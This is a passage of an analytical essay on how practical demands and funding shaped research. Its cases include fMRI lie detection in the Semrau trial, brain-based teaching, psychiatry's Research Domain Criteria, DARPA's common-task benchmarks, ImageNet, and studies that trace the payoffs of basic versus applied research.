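Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that the requirement for thousands of participants was too sweeping. By combining signals from across the brain, they got replicable results with 75 to 500 people for five of the six measures they tried. They also worried that an unnecessarily high requirement would stifle innovation, because big projects use well-tested tasks and seldom include rare groups.

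Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) answered by running the same method on a larger and more varied group of children. Of 64 links between brain and behaviour, 31 percent replicated with 1,000 people, 14 percent with 500 and none with 75. This is fairly strong evidence that the smaller samples work only for unusually strong links. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) found in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* that longer scans can partly make up for having fewer people. On average, 30-minute scans were the most cost-effective, saving 22 percent compared with 10-minute ones.

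This dispute matters for practical uses because most customers want to know about individuals. A court asks whether this defendant is lying, and a doctor asks which treatment will help this patient.

### Lie detection in court

Steven Laken founded Cephos in 2004, and the company later sold fMRI lie detection. In a typical experiment, volunteers "stole" a ring or a watch, then answered questions about it in the scanner and received a modest reward if they got away with lying. Laken reported accuracy between 86 and 97 percent, although accuracy was only 71 percent in a 2009 study of a mock sabotage.

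Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, wanted to use the method in his defence against charges of healthcare fraud. Laken scanned him for free in December 2009. The result was "not deceptive" for the first scan, about billing codes, and "deceptive" for the second, about charges for a particular test. Laken blamed fatigue and repeated the second scan about two weeks later, and Semrau passed.

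Laken gave a statistical reason for discounting the bad result. In one study the method had recognised truthful people as truthful only 6 percent of the time, and he wrongly concluded in his report that a "deceptive" verdict on someone who claimed to be honest was only 6 percent accurate. Suppose the scanner tests 100 honest people and 100 liars, and catches every liar. It clears 6 of the honest people and labels the other 94 as liars, so a "deceptive" verdict is right in 100 cases out of 194, or about 52 percent.

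In the same example, every "not deceptive" verdict is right, which is the kind of result the defence wanted. But the verdicts are all right only because the example assumes that the scanner catches every liar, and nobody had tested that on people facing prison.

The trial court excluded the evidence, and a unanimous appeals court upheld that decision in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Judge Jane Stranch, 2012). Nobody knew the test's error rate outside the laboratory, and it might be impossible to measure, since often only the defendant knows whether he is lying. Semrau was 63, while the volunteers in Laken's studies were 50 or younger. The prosecution had no chance to take part in the test. The result also covered his answers as a whole, so he could have lied about some of the important ones. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) supported the decision,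 at least given what people knew then.

The court set a higher standard than the journals had. According to Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*, the magistrate at the earlier hearing accepted that the method was testable and that researchers had published it in peer-reviewed journals, but it failed because he also asked about error rates in real use. The outside standard helped in this case because it addressed what the seller claimed. *Semrau* remains the leading American appeals ruling on the subject, and in 2026 fMRI lie detection still has no accepted place in American courts.

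### Brain science in the classroom

Educators mostly wanted conclusions from brain research and had little use for scans. In the 1990s many of them argued that children's first few years offer a brief chance to build better brains. The White House held a conference on early brain development in 1997, and the following year Georgia's governor asked for money to give every newborn a recording of classical music. The experiment that had made such music fashionable tested college students, whose spatial reasoning improved for about 15 minutes.

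John Bruer attacked this reasoning in an article called *Education and the Brain* (1997). He was president of the McDonnell Foundation, so the critic had been helping to pay for cognitive neuroscience. He accepted most of the findings that educators cited but thought the lessons did not follow from them:

- Young children form connections between nerve cells very quickly and later lose many of them. But many abilities go on improving after the number of connections falls, so more connections do not simply mean more learning.
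- A kitten that cannot use one eye during a certain early period may never see properly with it. But ordinary surroundings provide all the stimulation that vision needs, and reading and arithmetic have no known period of this kind.
- Rats with toys and companions grow more connections than rats in bare cages. But wild rats have complex surroundings anyway, so the experiment mostly shows the harm of deprivation, and adult rats benefit too.

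Bruer called the direct route from neuroscience to teaching "a bridge too far". He proposed two shorter bridges, one from neuroscience to cognitive psychology and another from cognitive psychology to the classroom. For example, psychologists found that some children start school without a mental number line, the sense that numbers run in order from smaller to larger. Teachers can act on this finding without knowing which part of the brain is involved.

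His criticism has held up well, though it did not stop the sale of brain-based teaching products. In 2020 Philip Newton and Atharva Salvi reviewed surveys of educators and found that about 89 percent believed pupils learn better when lessons match a visual or auditory "learning style", despite a lack of good evidence. The best-supported advice in 2026, such as spacing out practice and testing pupils on what they have studied, still comes mainly from behavioural experiments. The trade did more harm to the schools that bought the products than to neuroscience, since few neuroscientists changed their research to suit schools.

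### Psychiatry's search for new categories

The promises mattered most in psychiatry. American psychiatrists diagnose patients using the DSM, a manual that defines disorders by their symptoms. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, so two patients with the diagnosis can have only one symptom in common. Thomas Insel, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, doubted that studies of such mixed groups would find causes.

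Around 2010 his institute introduced the Research Domain Criteria as an alternative for research. Researchers using the criteria start from a basic function, such as the response to threat or reward, rather than from a diagnosis. They study it at several levels, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and patients' own reports. In 2013 Insel announced that the institute would move its research away from the manual's categories.

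Insel wanted better treatments, but he asked researchers for new basic concepts. He was in effect trying to give psychiatry a paradigm through grant policy. Franklin's theory of electricity won followers because it explained the Leyden jar, whereas Insel's institute introduced the new criteria before they had any comparable success. The institute presented them as a framework that researchers could revise, though, so they were less rigid than a new official theory.

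Marek and colleagues' findings suggest one reason for slow progress. Brain scans had even weaker links with mental health questionnaires than with tests of mental ability. In 2010, a researcher who followed the criteria with 25 participants, or even 200, had little chance of finding links that would replicate.

Insel himself told *Wired* in 2017 that about $20 billion had paid for a lot of interesting papers, but "I don't think we moved the needle" on suicide, hospital stays or recovery. That sum is about everything the institute spent in thirteen years, at roughly $1.4 billion a year, and it includes trials of treatments. Suicide rates also depend on access to care and to guns, which brain research could hardly change. Thirteen years may also have been too short to judge the research by its practical results, as hybrid corn took about thirty years to get from Shull's experiments to nearly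 all of Iowa's cornfields.

In 2016 the psychiatrist John Markowitz made a different complaint, that the institute's enthusiasm for neuroscience left too little money for clinical trials. If he was right, the promise of eventual cures had protected funding for basic research and left less for work with nearer uses. Vannevar Bush had feared the opposite, that applied research would drive out basic research.

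In 2026 psychiatrists still diagnose mainly by symptoms, and the Research Domain Criteria remain a framework for research. Imaging has had at least one clinical use, in a magnetic stimulation treatment for depression that American regulators cleared in 2022. The treatment uses fMRI to choose where to stimulate. A trial with 29 patients found a large benefit over sham treatment. But the treatment also delivers an unusually large amount of stimulation in five days, so the trial cannot show how much the scan contributed.

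### Which problems did the promises cause?

The new instrument and the pressure to publish explain the statistical errors better than promised uses do. A scanner that produces 130,000 measurements at once would have caused trouble in any field used to testing a few. Low statistical power was also common in research that used no scanner and had no obvious customer. In studies of sex differences in how animals find their way through mazes, Button and colleagues found median power of 18 percent for one kind of maze and 31 percent for another.

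*Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* reports that in cognitive neuroscience and psychology, higher-ranked journals publish studies with lower statistical power. This finding is consistent with editors rewarding striking results, but doesn't prove that they do.

Promised applications did a narrower kind of damage to cognitive neuroscience, by rewarding people for making claims about individuals before anyone had the evidence. Lie detection is the clearest case, since most of the supporting research came from the man who sold the test. He also had a commercial reason to explain away a failed scan. Brain-based teaching is a similar case, except that the sellers were usually not the researchers.

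Medical hopes also brought the field data it would probably have lacked otherwise. Partly to learn about drug use and mental illness, American health agencies paid for brain scans of nearly 12,000 children, which Marek and colleagues used in their study. Their largest source was UK Biobank, which Britain set up to study common diseases. Medical demand had encouraged weak claims about individual brains, and much of the later evidence against those claims came from data collected with medical funding.

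Markowitz's clinical trials are the best candidate for work that the field dropped and later needed, but nobody can say what they would have found. No country developed cognitive neuroscience without medical hopes, so the closest comparison is within the field. Maps of what brains have in common, which had few customers, have replicated well, while links between brain scans and individual traits, which many customers wanted, mostly have not. This comparison is imperfect because individual differences are harder to measure and would have caused researchers trouble even without customers.

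## How did measured tasks change AI research?

Neuroscientists decided what counted as a good brain study, even while courts and schools were waiting for results, but AI researchers gave up much of that control. In the late 1980s an American military agency began to choose their problems and score their answers. Over the next few decades AI went from a discredited subject to one of the fastest-moving fields in science. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that AI made its most dramatic progress after giving up its autonomy, and largely because it did. If they are right, AI is a serious counterexample to Polanyi.

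Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 researchers, officials and executives, read archives, and tracked five approaches to AI through 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. Their evidence is weaker for the early decades, because many leading figures had died and Koch and Peterson had to rely on former students and old interviews. Some of the officials they interviewed had introduced the new system themselves and had reason to remember it favorably. The paper counts start six years after the first contest, so they cannot show how the contests initially changed the field.

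### Rival schools with a generous patron

The founders of AI met at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The organisers supposed that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, but the founders disagreed about what intelligence was. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted programs to imitate human thinking. John McCarthy trusted formal logic, while Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many small specialised parts. All four agreed that a machine should manipulate symbols, an approach now called symbolic AI. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt instead built a neural network, a system that learns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. McCarthy later admitted that the schools had become "separate empires".

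Early AI researchers had no common test for their programs. They demonstrated them on toy problems, such as stacking virtual blocks, and hoped the same methods would work on harder ones, but they seldom did. A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves at a typical turn, so looking ten turns ahead means considering 35¹⁰ sequences, or about 2.8 quadrillion. A program that solves a small puzzle by checking every possibility can't check that many.

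One dispute produced a clear result in 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs about the limits of Rosenblatt's perceptron, which had a single layer of adjustable connections. For example, it cannot learn to output "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the inputs have weights a and b, and the output is "yes" when the weights of the active inputs add up to more than a threshold t. The output must be "no" when both inputs are off, so t is at least 0. It must be "yes" when either input is on alone, so a and b are each greater than t. But then a + b is also greater than t, so the output is wrongly "yes" when both inputs are on. Networks with more layers do not have this limit, but nobody yet had an efficient way to train them, and most computer scientists lost interest.

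The main patron of American AI was the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing work from 1962 to 1964, believed in funding people instead of projects. The agency gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and for decades it gave a few elite groups two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, recalled meetings where twenty or thirty grant holders helped the agency plan its next year or two of projects. Even in the 1980s, the agency's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. Grant holders avoided embarrassing one another in front of the managers, who therefore watched speakers for signs of nervousness.

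This resembles what Polanyi recommended, since scientists chose the problems and judged the results. But they lacked the shared opinion about good work that he relied on. Koch and Peterson think the researchers' freedom encouraged their divisions. The small size of the favoured group may also have contributed. Feigenbaum said that people outside it thought the funding was highly political, and an outsider with a better method had no easy way to show that it was better.

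### Four attacks on AI's funding

John Pierce, an executive at AT&T's Bell Labs, led the first two attacks. In 1966 a committee he chaired reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The committee wanted the government to keep supporting linguistics as a science, whether or not it helped translators. Funders mostly responded to the criticism of machine translation, and its funding largely ended.

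In 1969 Pierce published a harsher letter about speech recognition. He compared its appeal to that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline" and complained that the field had produced no simple, clear and sure knowledge. He also argued that people guess much of what they hear, so a general speech recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. The letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) reports that work resumed only after several years, when a visitor from the Japanese telephone company NTT took it up.

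In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but AI researchers still had to explain what their work would do for the armed forces. Edward Feigenbaum, at Stanford, said that "what we all knew about the military could be put in a thimble". ARPA's staff found the Stanford group's attempts so silly that they wrote the justifications themselves and never showed them to the researchers. For a few favoured labs, then, the demand for usefulness mainly affected the paperwork.

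Britain had no such protector. Its Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to review AI. In 1973 he reported that automation and the study of the brain were both worthwhile, but that attempts to connect them by building general-purpose robots had been disappointing. One reason he gave was that the number of possibilities explodes as problems get larger. British support for AI then shrank for about a decade.

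These critics were often right about the results, but a budget cut does not show which of several approaches is best, and at first the market did not show this either. In the 1980s investors funded expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. People had to enter every piece of knowledge by hand, and one medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered a rule excluding it. By the end of the decade the investment boom had collapsed and grants were scarce again.

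### How a common task works

DARPA still wanted speech recognition, but it had to convince people who remembered Pierce's letter. Koch and Peterson credit the solution to Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget in 1985. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, credit his colleague Charles Wayne in 1986. The method, called the common task framework, works like this:

1. The funder defines a task, such as transcribing recorded sentences, and gives every team the same examples with the correct answers.
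2. Each team builds a system by whatever method it likes.
3. A neutral tester runs the systems on new recordings that no team has seen. For DARPA this was the government's standards institute, NIST.
4. The tester reduces each system's mistakes to a single score.
5. The teams explain their methods to one another, and the next round begins.

For speech, the usual score is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

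A system that gets one word wrong and misses another in a ten-word sentence has an error rate of 20 percent.

The hidden recordings matter because a system can do well on familiar examples by memorising them, as researchers had learned in the 1960s. W. H. Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from fifty people, and later shared the data with other laboratories. One method, which its inventors had reported as 78.4 percent accurate, was only 19.6 percent accurate on the shared data. One of those inventors then trained his system on characters from forty of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first documented split between training and test data. Researchers had therefore developed part of the method that DARPA later imposed, without any patron demanding it.

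Numerical targets without shared tests had accomplished less. In the early 1970s ARPA asked several teams to build systems that could understand sentences drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy met the target in 1976. But the teams had used different sentences and grammars, so it was hard to tell from their scores whose method was better.

### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

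Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. A team under Raj Reddy at Carnegie Mellon entered a system based on hand-written rules. BBN, a research company, entered a statistical system called a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states. Each state has some probability of producing a given sound and of leading to each of the other states. Such systems look for the words that maximise

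P(sound | words) × P(words)

A statistical speech recognizer combines two probabilities, the chance that a sequence of words would produce the recorded sound and the chance that someone would say those words at all. Developers estimate both from examples, so the system needs no theory of grammar.

The statistical system won narrowly, which surprised everyone. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical system beat the rule-based one decisively. Linguists had dismissed statistical models as "dumb engineering", but this result was hard to reject because the test used recordings that nobody had seen.

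The winning idea, statistical speech recognition, predated the contests. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, says IBM took it up in the 1970s as a possible new use for its mainframe computers. IBM's researchers got much of their text from 100 million words of legal documents, which the company had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 their system could handle 5,000 words, but a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence. IBM did not call this work AI. Even in Reddy's group, a student, Kai-Fu Lee, was building a statistical recogniser at about the time of the contests. Researchers were already moving towards statistics, and the contests probably hastened a change that faster computers would have brought anyway.

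Pierce was wrong that speech recognition required a native speaker's understanding, since programs could produce useful transcripts without it. In the 1990s, *Speech Recognition Technology* argued that small improvements would never reach human performance, and called for more basic research and less hurry to sell a deficient technology. The gradual improvements continued, but the next big leap did need a different method.

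Cristianini has described AI's turn to data as a paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense. If it was, it was unusual, because researchers agreed on how to test whether a system worked long before they could agree on why it worked.

### ImageNet

ImageNet, the most famous benchmark, began without a funder's instructions. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton, set out to collect labelled pictures of nearly every kind of object. A mentor told her she had taken the idea too far. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that she and a student first calculated that the labelling would take more than 18 years. Online workers recruited through Amazon cut this to two years, though the project nearly exhausted her research budget. ImageNet came out in 2009 with 14 million pictures and attracted little attention.

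Li turned ImageNet into a contest to get people interested. Entrants' systems had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among a system's five best guesses. In 2010 and 2011 the winners used support vector machines, a method with well-understood mathematics, and the second winner barely improved on the first. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two students entered a neural network, AlexNet. It was right 85 percent of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner.

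Yann LeCun had built networks to read handwriting, with a design similar to AlexNet's, about twenty years earlier. One he described in 1998 had 60,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, while AlexNet had 60 million. Hinton's students could train AlexNet because they had far more pictures and two graphics chips designed for video games.

AlexNet soon became an example for other researchers to follow, much like a paradigm in Kuhn's narrow sense. Koch and Peterson find that papers on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, multiplied from 2013. Work on other approaches stayed at about its old level, so its share of the fast-growing field shrank. They call the result a monoculture. The paper counts alone cannot show that benchmarks caused it, since they would look much the same if researchers had simply moved to a better method. But Koch and Peterson also describe an incentive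 that would speed up the move. When a journal or conference expects a record score, the safest plan is to start from the current record-holding model and change it slightly.

### What did researchers gain?

Most clearly, measured tasks let rival schools compare their work. A team could also start from the best published system, so improvements accumulated. Funders no longer had to rely on researchers' own accounts of their progress. Some researchers hated being tested, and one compared it to "being in first grade again". Yet Orr and Kang report that others began testing their systems every hour, and that some laboratories joined the contests without DARPA money. This suggests that the tests were useful to researchers as well as to the funder.

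Why benchmarks worked for so long is still a puzzle. In theory, a test set is trustworthy only while it stays hidden, but researchers put the popular ones online and tuned their models to them for years. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt finds that accuracy scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, but the ranking of the models mostly does. Models that do better on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, generally do better on ImageNet too. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web data designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

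A crude benchmark can therefore guide a field if it ranks models in the right order. But *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites findings that the winner often depends on the test set and that random variation can be much larger than the reported gains. These findings could be consistent with Hardt's if large differences between models carry over to other test sets and small ones do not. Hardt's examples are mostly neural networks, so they don't show that a benchmark would rank a very different approach fairly.

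Hardt thinks benchmarks have become less reliable for today's language models. Developers train these models on huge amounts of internet text, and a weaker model may score higher because its training data included more material like the test. Many benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

### What did they lose?

During the 1990s researchers still cared about more than accuracy. Pat Langley, who edited the field's first journal, also encouraged plots of how accuracy rose with the number of training examples, which favoured methods that could learn from little data. Theorists worked on the same question. In the simplest version of a theory that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner has seen enough examples when their number reaches

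(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where H is the number of rules the learner can choose from, one of which is correct, ε is the error rate it may have, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing that target. With a million possible rules, and 5 percent for both ε and δ, about 340 examples are enough.

However, if each of AlexNet's 60 million parameters is a 32-bit number, the same formula gives about 27 billion examples. The network learned from little more than a million pictures. This is consistent with the theory, because the formula gives a number of examples that is sufficient but may not be necessary. But the theory could not explain why the best method in the field worked, and many researchers stopped waiting for one that could.

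Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht complained in 2017, while accepting a prize for earlier work, that deep learning was like alchemy. Yann LeCun answered that sticking to methods with good theory was like looking for lost keys under a street light. That is a fair defence of using deep learning, but not a reason to stop trying to explain it.

A score can also become a poor measure of what the customer needs. To improve its recommendations, the film rental company Netflix offered $1 million in 2006 for a program that predicted customers' ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own. The team that won three years later had combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used the full system, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work. By then it was also streaming films, so it could see what people watched and had less use for their ratings.

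### Who paid for neural networks in the lean years?

Neural networks were out of favour for most of the period from 1969 to 2012, but some researchers kept working on them. Hinton worked at four institutions between 1976 and 1986, including a unit of Britain's Medical Research Council. In 1986 he, the psychologist David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. It starts from the error in the output and works backwards, using calculus to find how a small change in each connection would affect that error. The US Navy's research office and a private foundation helped pay for the work.

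At Bell Labs, LeCun trained his networks on handwritten postcodes from the US Postal Service, and banks later bought the technology to read cheques. At one point it read more than 10 percent of the cheques deposited in the United States. But the networks did badly on larger and more complicated pictures, and researchers moved away from them again.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) came closest to Polanyi's ideal patron. It supports groups of researchers for years at a time without asking them for products. It helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987, and in 2004 it began a programme on neural computation and perception under his direction. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal took part, along with neuroscientists. The sums were small, but they paid for regular meetings among a scattered minority who took neural networks seriously. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published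 a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, which revived some interest. Researchers later found they could mostly do without this technique, so CIFAR's greatest contribution may have been keeping the group together. Although CIFAR funded open-ended research, it also supported and gave its name to CIFAR-10, one of the most popular benchmarks.

The parts of AlexNet had very different origins:

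| Ingredient | Where it came from | Who wanted it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Numerical analysis, psychology and computer science | A few researchers |
| The network's design | LeCun's work on handwriting | The postal service and banks |
| Graphics chips | Nvidia | People who played video games |
| Labelled pictures | Li's project | Hardly anyone |

The exploratory research and demand from customers, some of whom had no interest in AI, were both essential. The benchmark showed a sceptical field that the combination worked.

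### Did AI advance because it gave up its autonomy?

DARPA took away the field's power to choose its own problems and judge its own work, but left each team free to choose a method. This gave people outside the leading schools more freedom. BBN could succeed by getting a better score, without persuading linguists that statistics was respectable, and Hinton's students could do the same without persuading the experts on computer vision.

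The timing also weakens Koch and Peterson's thesis. Technology companies gained most of their power over the field after AlexNet, when only they could afford the data and computers for the largest networks. By Koch and Peterson's figures, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI in 2022, against about $6 billion from the US government. A researcher told AIhub that about twelve institutions had created the datasets behind at least half of all dataset use in machine learning. This concentration cannot explain AlexNet, which came before it, but it may explain why the field stayed on one path afterwards.

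Computers became far more powerful over the same decades. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that early machines were too weak to test the field's theories, so a contest in 1960 might have shown only that nothing worked. AI also became more varied during its lean years. Communications of the ACM suggests that this was because people had lost faith in the old approaches, which left room for new ones.

There is better evidence for the narrower claim that AI advanced partly because DARPA, an outsider, gave it a test that its rival schools had failed to agree on. This is an argument against leaving a divided field alone. It supports Bernal's case for planning science less than it seems to, because DARPA did not tell the researchers how to recognise speech.

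### Ideas whose value is not yet visible

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, accept that benchmarks worked but think the benchmarks "harvested what prior exploration had planted". They borrow the idea of exaptation from biology, where a trait that evolved for one purpose later serves another. For example, jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Similarly, the mathematics of backpropagation appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors that never mentioned neural networks. No one could have set a benchmark for it, because AI researchers did not know they needed it.

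Lotfi and colleagues argue that such ideas have to survive until someone finds a use for them, and that this is harder in a field that judges work by a single measure. Support vector machines looked better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, so most researchers switched to them, which was sensible at the time but proved misleading in the long run. A new method also has to compete with methods that others have spent years tuning. Researchers tried neural networks for translation in 1997, for instance, but statistical systems dominated until the mid-2010s.

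All the examples are ideas that survived, so it is hard to know how many others were lost. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will matter. The comparison is reasonable, but a funder can't use it to decide how much exploration to fund. One of their own cases also weakens their argument. A 2014 paper that introduced a new kind of image generator did not claim better results than existing methods, and a reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the leading conference accepted it.

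Their warning is more convincing for fields that have not agreed on a goal. People can easily agree on whether a picture contains a bird, but they disagree about what would make an AI system safe or understandable. In such a field, a benchmark would speed up progress towards whichever definition caught on first. The proxy tasks that safety researchers use carry the same risk. Lotfi and colleagues want funders and conferences to judge work by several standards at once and to give exploratory projects protected but limited time.

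AI's progress since 2024 has strengthened the case that benchmarks improve capability. That year the researcher François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that larger models were bringing diminishing returns. Models have improved rapidly since, and Lotfi and colleagues say that the leading benchmarks were largely saturated by mid-2026. Understanding has not improved as quickly. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, excelled in a contest that biologists had set up, and it contributed to a Nobel Prize in 2024. But Koch and Peterson note that AlphaFold brought biologists no closer to explaining how a protein folds.

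### Data, marketing and a test from sociology

DARPA gave AI researchers money when little was available, along with shared recordings and a neutral party to test their systems. Researchers might have built such tools without DARPA, as Highleyman and Li did, but neither of them could have supported a whole field for years.

Weak claims probably did more harm before the contests than after them. From the 1950s to the 1980s, researchers could raise money with a toy problem and a bold prediction. Hidden tests made that harder, but developers now use high scores to sell products. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that many of the benchmarks AI developers highlight are presented as measures of knowledge or reasoning in general but mostly test science and mathematics. It concludes that these benchmarks function more as marketing than as measurement.

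Neural networks are the clearest example of work that most of the field dropped and later needed. Their first decline came nearly twenty years before DARPA's contests, when researchers still had their autonomy, so the contests did not cause it. Later benchmarks contributed to the second decline, and then a benchmark brought neural networks back. It is not yet clear whether the field will also need the explainable methods it has since neglected.

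Sociology also lacks a paradigm, and in 2017 sociologists ran a common task of their own, the Fragile Families Challenge. They gave 160 teams data on several thousand children and asked them to predict outcomes such as school grades and eviction at age fifteen. As in speech recognition, the teams shared the data and faced a hidden test. The task let the sociologists compare methods, but even the best predictions were poor, and only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables.

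## What do studies of research funding show?

Researchers can't rerun the history of genetics, brain research or AI with less pressure to be useful, so since the 1960s they have studied thousands of grants, scientists and clinical trials to learn how this pressure affects research. The first large studies traced successful products back to the work behind them and reached opposite conclusions.

### Tracing successes back to their sources

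In the 1960s the US Defense Department used Project Hindsight to find out what its spending on science had bought. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons systems and looked for the research "events" that had made each one better than its predecessor. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson reported in 1967 that the teams had found about 700 events. Of these, 91 percent were technology and two events, or 0.3 percent, were research without a practical aim.

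The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, then commissioned a study called TRACES. Its researchers traced the history of five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the videotape recorder, and classified about 70 percent of 341 key events as research with no practical mission. In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps did a similar study of ten advances in heart and lung medicine. They judged 529 articles essential to those advances and found that 41 percent came from scientists who had no clinical goal at the time.

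| Study | Starting point | How far back it went | Share with no practical aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 weapons systems, each compared with its predecessor | About 20 years | 0.3 percent of events |
| TRACES | Five civilian innovations | About 50 years | 70 percent of events |
| Comroe and Dripps | Ten medical advances | No fixed limit | 41 percent of key articles |

Much of the disagreement comes from the time window. In TRACES, undirected research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so Hindsight's teams would have missed most of it. They also compared new weapons with the ones they replaced, which excluded any knowledge the two shared. For example, a new radar set and its predecessor both depend on nineteenth-century electromagnetic theory, so the comparison would leave that theory out. Sherwin and Isenson accepted that undirected science had been immensely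 valuable over fifty years or more.

The definition of basic research also affected the results. Comroe and Dripps asked whether each article investigated how something works, whatever its author's purpose, and by that test 62 percent were basic research. At least a fifth of the articles must therefore have been both basic and clinically motivated, which is what Stokes later called use-inspired basic research. In 2003 Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborns. They found that 2 to 21 percent of the research was basic, depending on the method, and concluded that the original method was unreliable.

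A deeper problem is that all three studies began with successes. Suppose a government funds 1,000 basic projects and 100 applied ones, and 50 of each contribute to some invention. Tracing the inventions back would show an even split between basic and applied work. It would miss that an applied project was ten times as likely to contribute, because it leaves out the projects that failed.

### Following grants forward

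In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) looked for patents that followed from 365,380 grants, nearly all those that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, usually one held by a university or hospital, but 31 percent produced research that private companies' patents cited. A funder who counted only the grant holders' own patents would miss most of the practical benefit.

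Because there is no agreed definition of a "basic" grant, Li and colleagues used several tests. They checked whether the grant's summary named a disease, whether the research concerned people, and whether the NIH had asked for research on the topic. For grants that named no disease, they also considered the complexity of the organism being studied, on the assumption that research on simple organisms such as yeast is probably further from producing a cure.

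Naming a disease in a grant made little difference. Company patents cited research from 35 percent of the grants that named one and 30 percent of those that didn't. Patient-oriented grants were no more likely to be cited than the rest, and grants for work on simple organisms were almost as likely to be cited as those for work on complex ones. Grants without a disease target took longer to lead to patents on approved drugs, but they eventually led to a similar number. Here too the time window mattered, because an early count would have favoured the disease grants.

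Patent citations are a rough measure of influence, because patent applicants include them for legal reasons and can leave out work that mattered. Li and colleagues counted only articles that a patent cited directly, which could understate the influence of basic research that reaches industry through a chain of other articles. The two groups of grants also differ less than their labels suggest, because every grant applicant had to satisfy an agency whose mission is better health. The results are good evidence that an NIH grant need not name a disease to be useful, but they provide little evidence about research with no practical sponsor.

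### Do scientists explore more when they are allowed to fail?

The economist Gustavo Manso has modelled why deadlines might discourage exploration. To illustrate the idea with made-up numbers, a scientist can use a familiar method that yields one good paper in each grant period, or try a new one that yields nothing in the first period but has a 20 percent chance of yielding eight papers in the second.

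| Funder's rule | Expected papers, familiar method | Expected papers, new method |
|---|---|---|
| No renewal without a paper in the first period | 2 | 0 |
| Two periods guaranteed, on the chosen method only | 2 | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 |
| Two periods guaranteed, free to change method | 2 | 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4 |

In this example, extra time is not enough. The scientist should explore only if she can also go back to the old method when the new one fails.

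The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, appoints biologists for about five years at a time, lets them change projects, and gives those it drops two more years of money. NIH grants often last only three years and pay for a specified project. Like ARPA in its early AI grants, the institute funds people rather than specified projects, but it also has outside experts review their work.

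In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who depended mostly on NIH funding. They dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group, and gave more weight to prize winners whose records resembled those of the institute's scientists. By their preferred estimate, an appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent and the number that ranked in the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent.

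The institute's scientists also failed more often. They published about 35 percent more papers that, allowing for age, did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Their topics were newer and overlapped less with their earlier work. This fits with their taking bigger risks and is harder to explain if the institute had simply picked better scientists.

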